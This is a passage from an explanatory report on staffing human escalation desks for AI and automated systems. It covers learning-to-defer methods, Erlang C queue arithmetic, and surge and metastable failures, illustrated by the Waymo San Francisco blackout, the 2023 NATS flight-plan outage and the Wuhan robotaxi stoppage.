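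Raising the fee reduces the number of cases that go to people, and some methods give each expert a separate fee. But a fee that suits a full team is wrong on a day when half the team is off. Alves and colleagues therefore replaced the fee with a table of capacities. The firm divides its cases into batches, such as one day's work, and states how many cases each expert can take in each batch. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right on a case, and another estimates the same for each expert. An optimisation program then assigns the whole batch at once to get as many cases right as possible without exceeding anyone's limit. Training gives more weight to cases where an error would be more serious.

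Their method also needs only one expert's answer per training case. Standard training for a team requires every expert's answer to every case, which few firms have because one person normally handles each case.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public set of a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and the system divided them among the software and nine simulated analysts, whose error rates varied with the details of the application. Over six scenarios, the method reduced errors, weighted by seriousness, by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the leading rival in five scenarios. In the sixth, where a false alarm counted about 1% as much as a missed fraud, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

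The experiment shows that matching cases to analysts helps, but not how many cases to escalate. Alves and colleagues gave the software only about a tenth of the alerts so they could test how well the method modelled the analysts. A real firm would give the software far more. They also warn that the best analysts may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. Assigning everyone some cases at random would give a fair comparison and fresh training data.

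### Experts who tire, change or go home

Those capacities limit how many cases a person takes but leave accuracy constant through the day. Work from 2026 drops that assumption.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already handled in the session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The escalation rule takes the current case and the running count as inputs. Training rewards correct final answers and penalises the rule if the share of cases sent to the person falls outside a set range. Each escalation therefore affects later cases too, because it leaves the person a little more tired.

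They tested the rule on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. They measured, roughly, the team's accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between person and software. The new rule scored between 0.9 and 3 points above the best competing method on each set. In another test on the everyday objects, they trained each method for the fatigue pattern it would face. The new rule led by 0.8 points when the simulated expert stayed sharp and by 5 points when the expert tired quickly.

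"Quickly" here means that accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. That is much steeper than the real decline Zhang and colleagues cite, in which radiologists reading mammograms went from finding 78% of what they should to 66% over 100 readings. The rule still beat its rivals when the simulated expert followed the radiologists' curve. However, all the experts were simulated, every case tired them equally, and they did not recover within a session. Breaks like those at May Mobility would therefore have no effect in this model, though a break is probably the first thing to try at a real desk.

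The main version of Mou and colleagues' rule learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change with time, without assuming a particular curve. It uses the case and the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. The evidence that accuracy changes includes a study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Nine people who labelled everyday images online also lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions, even though they passed the official attention checks.

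On everyday images, the rule raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a rule that ignored time. The experts in this test were simulated, following the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Mou and colleagues then replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. On hate speech the gains were around one point. On chest X-rays the team's score for separating patients with and without a finding rose from 0.79 to 0.84 (1 is perfect), but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

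The expert's record mattered surprisingly little. Without it, the image system lost at most 0.36 points, since the time in the session already predicted most of the change. A firm whose staff tire in a regular way might therefore get most of the benefit by escalating fewer cases towards the end of a shift, without scoring each worker minute by minute. (Mou and colleagues worry that employers could use such records for surveillance.) The record helps more when someone has an unusually bad day, but the system gets results only for cases it escalates, so if it stops sending work to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

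Occasional experiments would solve this, and Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) build them into the method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Experts come and go, their accuracy drifts, and after each case the system learns only whether the chosen answer or expert was right. Now and then the system picks at random among all the available answers and experts. Dang and colleagues prove a limit on *regret*, the total loss beyond that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. Over T cases, regret grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the average per case shrinks towards zero, but halving the guaranteed average takes eight times as many cases. A random choice also sometimes means giving an answer that the model rates as wrong. A shop might accept that on small refunds, but a robotaxi company could not accept it in traffic.

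In this proof, the list of available experts can change from case to case, but it can't depend on what the system has just done. The proof therefore doesn't cover an expert who is busy because the system sent them ten cases in a row. The methods of Alves, Zhang and Mou also have no queue, so each case reaches its expert at once. The actual waiting time needs a separate calculation.

### From escalations to staff

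At 1,200 requests an hour, with 5% escalated and six minutes a case, the shop has 60 escalated cases an hour and an offered load of 6, meaning six people's worth of work. Six people on duty would not be enough, because cases arrive irregularly and time lost when staff are idle can't be made up later, so the backlog tends to grow without limit. The shop therefore has to decide how much spare capacity to pay for beyond six people.

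The standard answer is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. For offered load A and c people on duty, the chance that a new case has to wait is

P = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (Aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − A)

Each term in the bracket is proportional to how often the desk is in a particular state: 1 for nobody busy, A for one person busy, A²/2! for two, and so on. X covers all the time when everyone is busy, with or without a queue. P is therefore the share of time in which a newcomer finds nobody free. With A = 6 and c = 8, X is 166.6 and the other terms add up to 300.1, so P is 166.6 ÷ 466.7, or 36%. The mean wait, counting the cases that don't wait at all, is

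P × handling time ÷ (c − A)

which gives 0.36 × 6 ÷ 2, or 1.1 minutes.

| People on duty | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 61% | 3.7 minutes | 12% |
| 8 | 75% | 36% | 1.1 minutes | 1.3% |
| 9 | 67% | 20% | 24 seconds | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 9 seconds | under 0.1% |

One absence on a team of eight more than triples the mean wait. If the shop has promised to answer 95% of escalated cases within ten minutes, eight people can easily meet that target, but seven can't. Adding a tenth person saves each customer about 15 seconds, which would hardly matter at a refund desk but might justify the salary when a car is stopped at a junction.

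The formula can also be used to calculate how much waiting one more escalation adds. Suppose the shop lowers its threshold slightly, and 70 cases an hour reach the eight people instead of 60. The mean wait rises from 1.1 to 3.8 minutes, and customers' total waiting time rises from 64 to 267 minutes per hour. Each of the ten extra cases therefore adds about 20 minutes of waiting, most of it for other people. The D in the escalation rule should be this full amount, which depends on how busy the desk already is, rather than a fixed price for human time.

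Keeping the same ten-minute promise takes 4, 8, 14 and 32 people at the four thresholds in the earlier table, always two more than the offered load. The team of 32 is efficient, with its people busy 94% of the time, but it can absorb only 7% more work before it falls permanently behind, compared with a third more for the team of eight. Staffing a large desk by waiting time alone therefore leaves almost no room for a wrong forecast.

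### Where the formula fails

Erlang C describes a desk where cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, nobody gives up waiting, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Real desks depart from each of these assumptions, with different effects on the wait.

The assumption that cases arrive at a steady rate fails every day. If the shop averages 60 cases an hour but gets 80 between six and seven in the evening, the offered load in that hour is 8 and eight people can't keep up. A planner has to apply the formula hour by hour, and even then it isn't useful for a surge, when cases are not independent at all.

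Some customers close the chat before an agent replies, and most Waymo cars move on before they get an answer. Each departure shortens the queue, so the formula overstates the wait for those who stay. This is good when a Waymo car has moved on, but a customer who leaves a refund queue may return the next day, angrier, as a new case.

Handling times can vary more or less than the formula assumes, and a common approximation adjusts for this by multiplying the mean wait by (1 + v²) ÷ 2, where v is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean. If every case took exactly six minutes, v would be zero and the wait would halve. If nine cases in ten took three minutes and the tenth took 33, the average would still be six minutes, but v would be 1.5 and the mean wait would rise from 1.1 to 1.7 minutes. So a desk that mixes quick confirmations with long investigations needs more people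 than the formula gives for its average handling time.

Erlang C also assumes that anyone on duty can take any case. Splitting the eight people into two teams of four, one for refunds and one for deliveries, and giving each team half the cases keeps utilisation at 75% but raises the mean wait from 1.1 to 3.1 minutes, because one team may be idle while the other has a queue. Waymo's certificates for each type of question lengthen waits in the same way unless most agents hold most of them. Lykouris and Weng similarly conclude that, in moderation, a separate queue for every type of post wastes reviewers' time, and they propose grouping types that take about equally long to review.

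Finally, all eight people on duty must be available at once, so a firm that gives its agents as much break time as May Mobility does has to roster nine.

### Cases that arrive in batches

Sometimes one event produces many cases by design. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles that uses "look-ahead assistance". When a car detects trouble ahead, it sends its situation to the centre, where software simulates several ways the next moments might unfold. Each simulated scene goes to a different person, who picks or draws a path, so the car has the answers before it needs them. The centre may also send the same scene to several people and compare their answers. Larger batches make the car safer because people have considered more possibilities, but they create sudden surges of work for the staff.

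Suppose the refund desk's 60 cases an hour come from a courier in three files of 20. The offered load is still 6, but if a file arrives when all eight people are free, 12 of its 20 cases have to wait, the last of them for nine minutes on average. The mean wait over the whole file is 2.9 minutes, nearly three times the Erlang C figure. Waits are longer still when files arrive close together.

Growth doesn't solve this problem if the batches grow along with the team. When cases arrive one by one and independently, a larger team has an easier time because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. Daw and colleagues prove that when batch size and staff numbers grow in proportion, the fluctuations stay as large relative to the staff as before. The queue comes to behave like the water in a reservoir, which rises suddenly with each storm and drains in between. They base the number of staff on the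 probability that this level exceeds what the team can handle. The bell curve usually used to estimate such probabilities may be unreliable when batches are rare and people deal with them quickly, especially for the extreme peaks that matter here.

They still conclude that remote support is substantially more efficient than a safety driver in each car, because it takes less human work. If a car needs ten people for one minute in every hour of driving, it uses ten minutes of human work, while a safety driver uses 60. The spare staff needed for peaks reduce that saving.

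### How many robots one person can attend

Robotics has a quicker estimate, *fan-out*, which starts from the machine instead of the desk. If a robot can run for a time N without attention and then needs a person for a time I, one person can attend

(N + I) ÷ I

robots. A car that drives for 19.5 minutes between requests and then needs an agent for 30 seconds gives a fan-out of 40.

This is an upper limit, reached only if the person moves from car to car without a pause and each car asks for help only when the person is free. By this estimate, a company with 400 such cars would need ten agents, but all ten would be busy every second and cars would queue. The Erlang C queueing formula gives a mean wait of about 20 seconds with 11 agents and about 7 seconds with 12, when each agent covers about 33 cars.

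The time I, like the handling time, includes the time an agent spends working out what is happening. N depends on where the robots are. If road works across the city cut the driving time between requests from 19.5 minutes to 9.5, the fan-out falls to 20, and the same 400 cars need 20 agents, without allowing for waiting.

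## Why queues collapse when many cases fail at once

Road works across a city might double the help a robotaxi fleet needs, but a power cut can multiply it within an hour, as Waymo found in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. The outages began at around 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, although Waymo noticed some dark traffic signals as early as noon. At first, its cars handled these signals and only sometimes needed an agent's confirmation before crossing. Waymo reports no notable trouble at junctions during those hours, though its depots lost power and it began calling cars back at about 3 pm.

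At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Cars waited for confirmation, some in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights blinking. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out.

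Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In its filing to the state regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or nearly two per vehicle. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* both mistake these stops for cars when they report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The stop total overstates the effect of slow answers because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but it also omits waits of less than two minutes.

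After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals, while the figures Waymo's spokesperson gave KQED add up to 64, including two by first responders. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

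### One cause, many identical questions

On any day when something breaks, a desk that averages 60 cases an hour can receive 180 in an hour. The Erlang C formula assumes that cases are independent, and demand would then vary much less. With the same average, the desk would receive more than 80 cases in about one hour in 180, and would probably not receive 180 cases in an hour even once in the age of the universe.

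In San Francisco, hundreds of cars running the same software encountered dead traffic signals on the same evening. When every car has a reason to request human help at the same time, a large team loses its usual advantage over a small one.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation step "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that the step worked in smaller outages. It is now adapting the step to its present scale. This explanation is plausible. If an early fleet had 50 cars, a few agents could handle its confirmation requests during a blackout. With the same rule, 829 cars would send more than 16 times as many requests, even if they were no worse at crossing junctions. A rule that refers uncertain cases to a person therefore needs review each time the fleet grows.

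Waymo has not published the number of requests, so the workload can only be estimated roughly. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, a high estimate given that Waymo says requests normally take a matter of seconds. The checks would have taken about 58 hours in total, roughly the work of five people from noon to 11 pm. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later, so the day's total is unlikely to explain the backlog. Either the requests bunched together, as Waymo's phrase "concentrated spike" suggests, or the checks took much longer than usual at crowded junctions. If half the crossings had fallen between 5 and 6 pm, checking them would have occupied 29 people for that hour, in addition to normal requests from other cities.

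### Two hours of surge, ten hours of recovery

The eight people on the same refund desk can clear 80 cases an hour, and 60 normally arrive. If a fault at a courier company raises escalations to 180 an hour from 5 pm to 7 pm, the backlog grows by 100 cases an hour and reaches 200. Once arrivals return to 60 an hour, the desk can reduce the backlog by only 20 cases an hour, so it takes ten more hours, until 5 am, to catch up.

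The longest wait is two and a half hours. The 960 cases that arrive between the start of the surge and the end of the backlog wait 75 minutes on average, compared with about one minute on a normal day. Most of these cases are unrelated to the courier's fault and arrive during the ten hours after it ends.

The recovery time is

surge length × (surge rate − capacity) ÷ (capacity − normal rate)

The denominator is the spare capacity on an ordinary day, and small changes in it have large effects.

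| People on duty | Cases cleared per hour | Waiting when the surge ends | Hours to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 220 | 22 |
| 8 | 80 | 200 | 10 |
| 9 | 90 | 180 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 160 | 4 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 2 |
| 18 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the staff from eight people to ten shrinks the backlog by only a fifth but cuts the recovery time from ten hours to four. In the earlier staffing table, adding the tenth person saved each customer only about 15 seconds.

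Large, efficient desks take longest to recover. The team of 32 from the same example receives 300 cases an hour and can clear 320. If its escalations also triple for two hours, 1,160 cases are waiting at the end, and the team needs 58 hours to clear them.

The real recovery might be shorter, because a manager can call people in and fewer customers write at night. But the calculation also assumes that a backlog creates no new work, which is often false.

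### Overload that outlasts its trigger

People who wait too long tend to write again. Suppose one in ten waiting cases produces a duplicate each hour, and each duplicate takes staff six minutes, like any other case. The same two-hour surge now leaves about 221 cases in the queue. They produce 22 duplicates an hour, but the desk has spare capacity for only 20, so the queue keeps growing even though the courier has fixed its fault and customers have no more new problems than usual.

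If the surge had lasted 90 minutes, about 162 cases would have been waiting. They would produce only 16 duplicates an hour, so the desk would recover, but it would take nearly 17 hours. The tipping point is 200 waiting cases, where duplicates use up all the spare capacity.

Computer scientists call this a *metastable failure*, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. In the standard example, a "retry storm", programs resend requests that a slow server has not answered in time, and the repeated requests keep the server slow. Such failures are rare overall but common among the cloud outages that make the news. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which retries were the most common sustaining cause and contributed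 to more than half.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retry storm on a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The server is about 86% busy, like the refund desk with seven people. A client program resends any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge. After a larger one, unanswered requests pile up without limit even though new requests return to 30 per step, and useful output collapses because the server spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

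Farahbakhsh and colleagues think queues collapse because two sensible practices combine: clients repeat unanswered requests, and servers take requests in whatever order they come. In their view, turning work away, the usual response to overload, treats only a symptom. In the simulation, the failure disappears if clients wait longer before each successive repeat. Serving original requests before repeats works even better, because clients don't have to add these delays. At the refund desk, this would mean merging a customer's duplicate requests into one case before anyone reads them.

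This advice helps designers, but it comes too late for a manager whose desk is already overloaded. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its engineers' handbook, explains why a return to normal demand may not be enough by then. Suppose a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 probably won't help, because the surviving servers fail as fast as the others restart. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

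A desk can also lose capacity under strain, though people don't crash in this way. Waymo lets tired agents log out, for example, and exhausted agents who stay may work more slowly. Either effect reduces the spare capacity needed for recovery.

Waymo's account does not establish whether its backlog in San Francisco was metastable. The blackout that triggered the backlog continued past that evening (21,000 customers still had no power the next day, according to Transport Topics), and Waymo took its cars off the road within an hour of the surge. The company also does not mention its cars sending repeat requests. The blackout is clear evidence of overload from a common cause, but weaker evidence that the overload would have sustained itself. However, some other effects that keep a queue from recovering do seem to have been present.

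### Late answers and blocked cars

An answer can arrive too late to be useful. Google gives the example of a web search that has waited ten seconds in a queue. The user has probably refreshed the page by then, so answering the first request is wasted effort, and the refresh has added a second one. Requests from robotaxis also become outdated. If a car sends a request to check whether it is safe to cross, the answer depends on who is at the junction now. An agent who opens the request five minutes late must study a new scene, or may find that the car has already moved on. As the queue grows, agents spend more of their time on outdated requests.

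Serving cases in order of arrival makes this worse. In the refund example, about 900 of the 960 customers then wait more than ten minutes. Google suggests that an overloaded service take the newest request first. The refund desk would then serve 760 customers almost at once and leave the other 200 waiting six hours on average. The total waiting time would be the same. Taking the newest first would be unfair to people who want their money back, but it could suit questions from cars, where the oldest ones are the least likely to matter.

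Stopped cars also block each other. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. If cars are stopped in a line and an agent answers the fifth, nothing moves until someone has dealt with the first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some cars may need to be freed before others, which is hard if a company's system treats each car as independent. He also suspects that robotaxi companies in general are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Poor sorting could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He says this is speculation about the San Francisco case, and Waymo has not published the data that could test it.

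The blocked cars also led to calls to Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and other first responders. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times during the blackout, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives attributed both the slow remote assistance and the slow hotline to the surge in requests, according to SFCTA. SFCTA does not report that the same people staffed both, but the explanation would make sense if they did, because each hotline call would take someone away from the cars.

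Even separate teams for remote assistance and the hotline could have been overwhelmed one after the other. When remote assistance answers a car late, the car sits at a junction, where it holds up a fire engine, and someone then calls the hotline. The company needs enough hotline staff to handle a bad hour at the remote-assistance desk, which is also when ordinary riders want help. A state law, AB 1777, requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds from 1 July 2026.

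### Who was at fault

Waymo blamed the scale of the outage and its own caution. In January it told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's new rules to address. But Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. The cars' software did not seem to him to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its vehicles started having trouble.

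The surge arithmetic supports his point about timing. At the refund desk, each hour of surge adds 100 cases and five hours of recovery, so stopping an hour sooner would halve both. By its own account, Waymo waited about 55 minutes after requests began to surge before stopping. It had known since mid-afternoon that the blackout was large enough to reach its depots.

Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing. The utility had also been too optimistic about when the power would return, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both reasons for waiting are partly justified, but neither required Waymo to keep accepting new riders while its agents fell behind.

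Koopman's distinction between software and management is a little too neat, though. The rule that made cars send a request and then wait was part of the product, and Waymo has changed it. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. To address the management problem, it has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Both changes seem sensible, but the first may matter more because it removes the shared reason for the requests.

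City officials disputed parts of Waymo's account. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said problems with the cars began almost immediately, whereas Waymo says they began at about 5 pm. Hourly counts of stops would help settle this, but the company's filing gives only a total. Carroll also said city responders moved many of the stalled cars, while Waymo knows of two such cases. At the hearing Waymo apologised, and Cooper conceded that "we did not perform well" on communication, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But Waymo's representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

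Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference. Jain is probably right, since the requests were waiting for any agent to become free. He also said Waymo can increase the number of agents as demand rises. If Waymo could already do this in December, it did not add them quickly enough.

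Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED afterwards that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Her description fits any desk a planner staffs by waiting times alone. Blackouts are also not unusual. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman both call for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, to ensure the operator can handle a large-scale failure.

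### Sixty flight plans an hour

Air traffic control has used human fallbacks for much longer, and a single bad case caused a similar collapse there. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the British air traffic service NATS lost the use of the software that prepares flight plans for its controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the day in detail.

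At 8:32 am the software received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace and selected the code DVL, which it matched to Deauville in France. In the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the flight would leave British airspace well before entering it. The software shut itself down to avoid giving controllers bad data. A backup took over. It could have covered for a broken machine, but it ran the same faulty code and shut down too when it received the same plan. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

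That left people to enter the plans by hand. The software typically handled 700 to 800 an hour when busy, and about 900 at its peak. Staff could enter about 60. They had seven terminals, because their usual job was to correct the few plans the software rejected. Automatic processing did not resume until 2:27 pm. At 750 plans an hour, the software would have processed about 4,400 during the outage, while staff could have entered about 350.

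NATS already had four hours of flight data in the system. But it goes out of date as aircraft change speed or route, and NATS estimates that after about two hours the changes come in faster than people can type them. The backlog also created some of its own work, as duplicates do at the refund desk, because airlines make more changes when they look for other routes and departure times to avoid the delays.

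A retry loop prolonged the failure. The system that delivers flight plans removed a plan from its queue only after the software had finished processing it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan went through again and shut the software down. Expert help was also slow to come. The on-call specialist was at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within half an hour.

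Meanwhile NATS cut traffic to a level at which its staff could keep flight data up to date. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11 am, then 60 from 12:30 pm and 30 from 1 pm, and lifted the last limits just after 6 pm. Staff concentrated on flights already in the air. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, and cost perhaps £75 million to £100 million in total.

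Hiring enough people to replace the software was not realistic. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more staff around the clock, for the busiest seven months of the year, to reach 80% of the automatic rate by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year, so they would have to prevent a failure of this size every seven to nine years to pay for themselves. NATS also expected so much manual typing to cause more errors. The review panel accepted both objections but told NATS to look for other ways to keep more flights moving.

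### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the first cars stalled at 8:57 pm and that the company had over 1,000 in the city. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers spent up to two hours in them. Police said nobody was hurt.

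The police blamed a suspected system failure, still under investigation, so the cause was probably not a shortage of remote agents, as it was in San Francisco, but many people still needed help at once. A passenger named Lu, whose car had stopped on a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides, filmed his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. The line repeatedly disconnected him automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, and he eventually got through on another number. If 100 passengers call within a few minutes and eight agents each take six minutes per call, the last caller waits for more than an hour.

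## What the system should do when no one answers in time

Any desk will sometimes fail to answer a case in time, so a firm has to decide beforehand what the system will do when that happens. *SARC* (2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents. It asks firms to state how long each kind of escalation can wait before the harm becomes hard to undo, and to compare that limit with the expected wait from the Erlang C formula. In its example, an AI purchasing agent holds any order of €50,000 or more for a manager's decision. If no manager responds within 600 seconds, the system denies the order.

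Checking only that the average wait is below the limit is too lenient. In the earlier staffing table, a refund desk with seven people had an average wait of 3.7 minutes, but 12% of cases waited longer than the ten-minute limit. At 60 cases an hour, about seven customers an hour would get the system's default action.

### Waiting, stopping or going ahead

The simplest default is to keep waiting, which is right when nothing gets worse in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which only the action that needs approval waits. The agent can tell the user that approval is pending and work on other tasks. Once a person approves, the system resumes the saved action exactly where it stopped.

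Acting on an approval after a long wait can be a mistake, because a refund approved at noon may be wrong by evening if the parcel has turned up. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking again just before the action runs. In a scripted test of 42 cases, the proposed system found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated, and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The comparison system was designed never to recheck, so the test doesn't show how often approvals go stale in practice.

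Waiting is harmful when the waiting system is blocking others or running out of power. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that some ran out of battery and some needed towing.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. Stopping does little harm if a truck can leave the freeway first, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance, and its passenger may be stuck beside moving trucks, as in Wuhan. A car should therefore request help while it can still reach a safe place to stop, so that it can pull over if nobody answers. Motional's cars usually stop before they request help, and by then they may be unable to reach such a place.

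The system can also proceed on a cautious assumption, as Waymo's cars do when they treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. This avoids blocking the road, but the assumption may not fit the situation. Waymo says police had to direct traffic at some junctions during the San Francisco blackout, and a car there has to follow the officer. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo has recalled its robotaxis over how they handle manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes.

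Whom the caution protects also matters. When the pandemic sent video reviewers home in 2020, YouTube could remove only what its remaining staff could check or let software remove more videos without review. It chose the software, and removals more than doubled in a quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The share of appeals that ended with the video restored rose from 25% to 50%. This protected viewers at the expense of people whose videos broke no rule. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that creators appealed less than 3% of removals, so we can't tell from appeals how many of the other videos were harmless.

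YouTube limited the damage by generally not issuing "strikes", the penalties against a creator's account, unless a person had reviewed the video. The software could still take actions that were easy to reverse.

Facebook relied more on human reviewers for posts about suicide and self-injury. With fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer of these posts and prioritized the most harmful, according to Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020). Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that the number it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in a quarter. The shortage of reviewers may not explain the whole drop, since the figure had been 5 million two quarters earlier. Facebook also couldn't always offer appeals, which made its mistakes harder to correct.

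### Declining a case or promising an answer later

The system should decline by default when a wrong action would do serious or permanent harm. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives the examples of permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. If nobody approves such an action in time, the system cancels or holds it, depending on the organisation's settings. *SARC* warns against approving by default, because actions would then go ahead without a person's approval whenever the desk was busy.

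Denying a purchase order usually delays the company, but denying a refund leaves the shop with the customer's money, perhaps illegally. The safe state from the first example is better for a refund because the request stays open and the shop promises a later answer. The delay still hurts a customer who needs the money for rent, and the shop has to be able to keep its promise.

### Stopping new work before it joins the queue

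If the backlog keeps growing, the remaining choice is load shedding, which limits how much work enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that limiting the reviewers' workload isn't enough, because the backlog grows without bound if work keeps entering faster than they can do it. A separate route for urgent cases needs a limit too, or a second queue forms in front of it.

In the earlier two-hour surge at the refund desk, taking cases in order left 960 customers waiting 75 minutes on average. If the desk instead accepted only the 80 cases an hour it can clear and gave everyone else an appointment straight away, it would postpone 200 cases. It could clear those by 5 am, using its spare capacity of 20 an hour. The staff would do the same amount of work, but the other 760 customers would hardly wait, and the 200 would know when to expect an answer, so they would have less reason to write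 again.

Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* describes how Amazon's servers reject excess requests early and discard any that have waited too long to be useful. The servers also put requests that finish a job ahead of requests that start one, so that customers can complete what they start. For a robotaxi company, this means refusing new riders while cars finish their current trips.

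Load shedding can make a service look better than it is. If a server instantly rejects 60% of requests, its typical response time will look very short, so Yanacek excludes rejected requests from that measure. The refund desk should likewise exclude its instant "come back later" messages from its waiting times. It should also count the cases it postpones, because otherwise a manager who watches only the queue will see no reason to hire more staff.

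### A threshold that moves with the backlog and the software

Load shedding protects the desk by turning cases away. A firm can also let the software handle more cases itself. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses a mathematical model, instead of the fixed threshold discussed earlier, to determine when a firm should do this.

Cases arrive at random, and the software gives each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The software's reliability also changes at random, from a normal state to one or more worse ones. In a worse state, the same score means a higher expected loss, and the increase is greatest for high scores.

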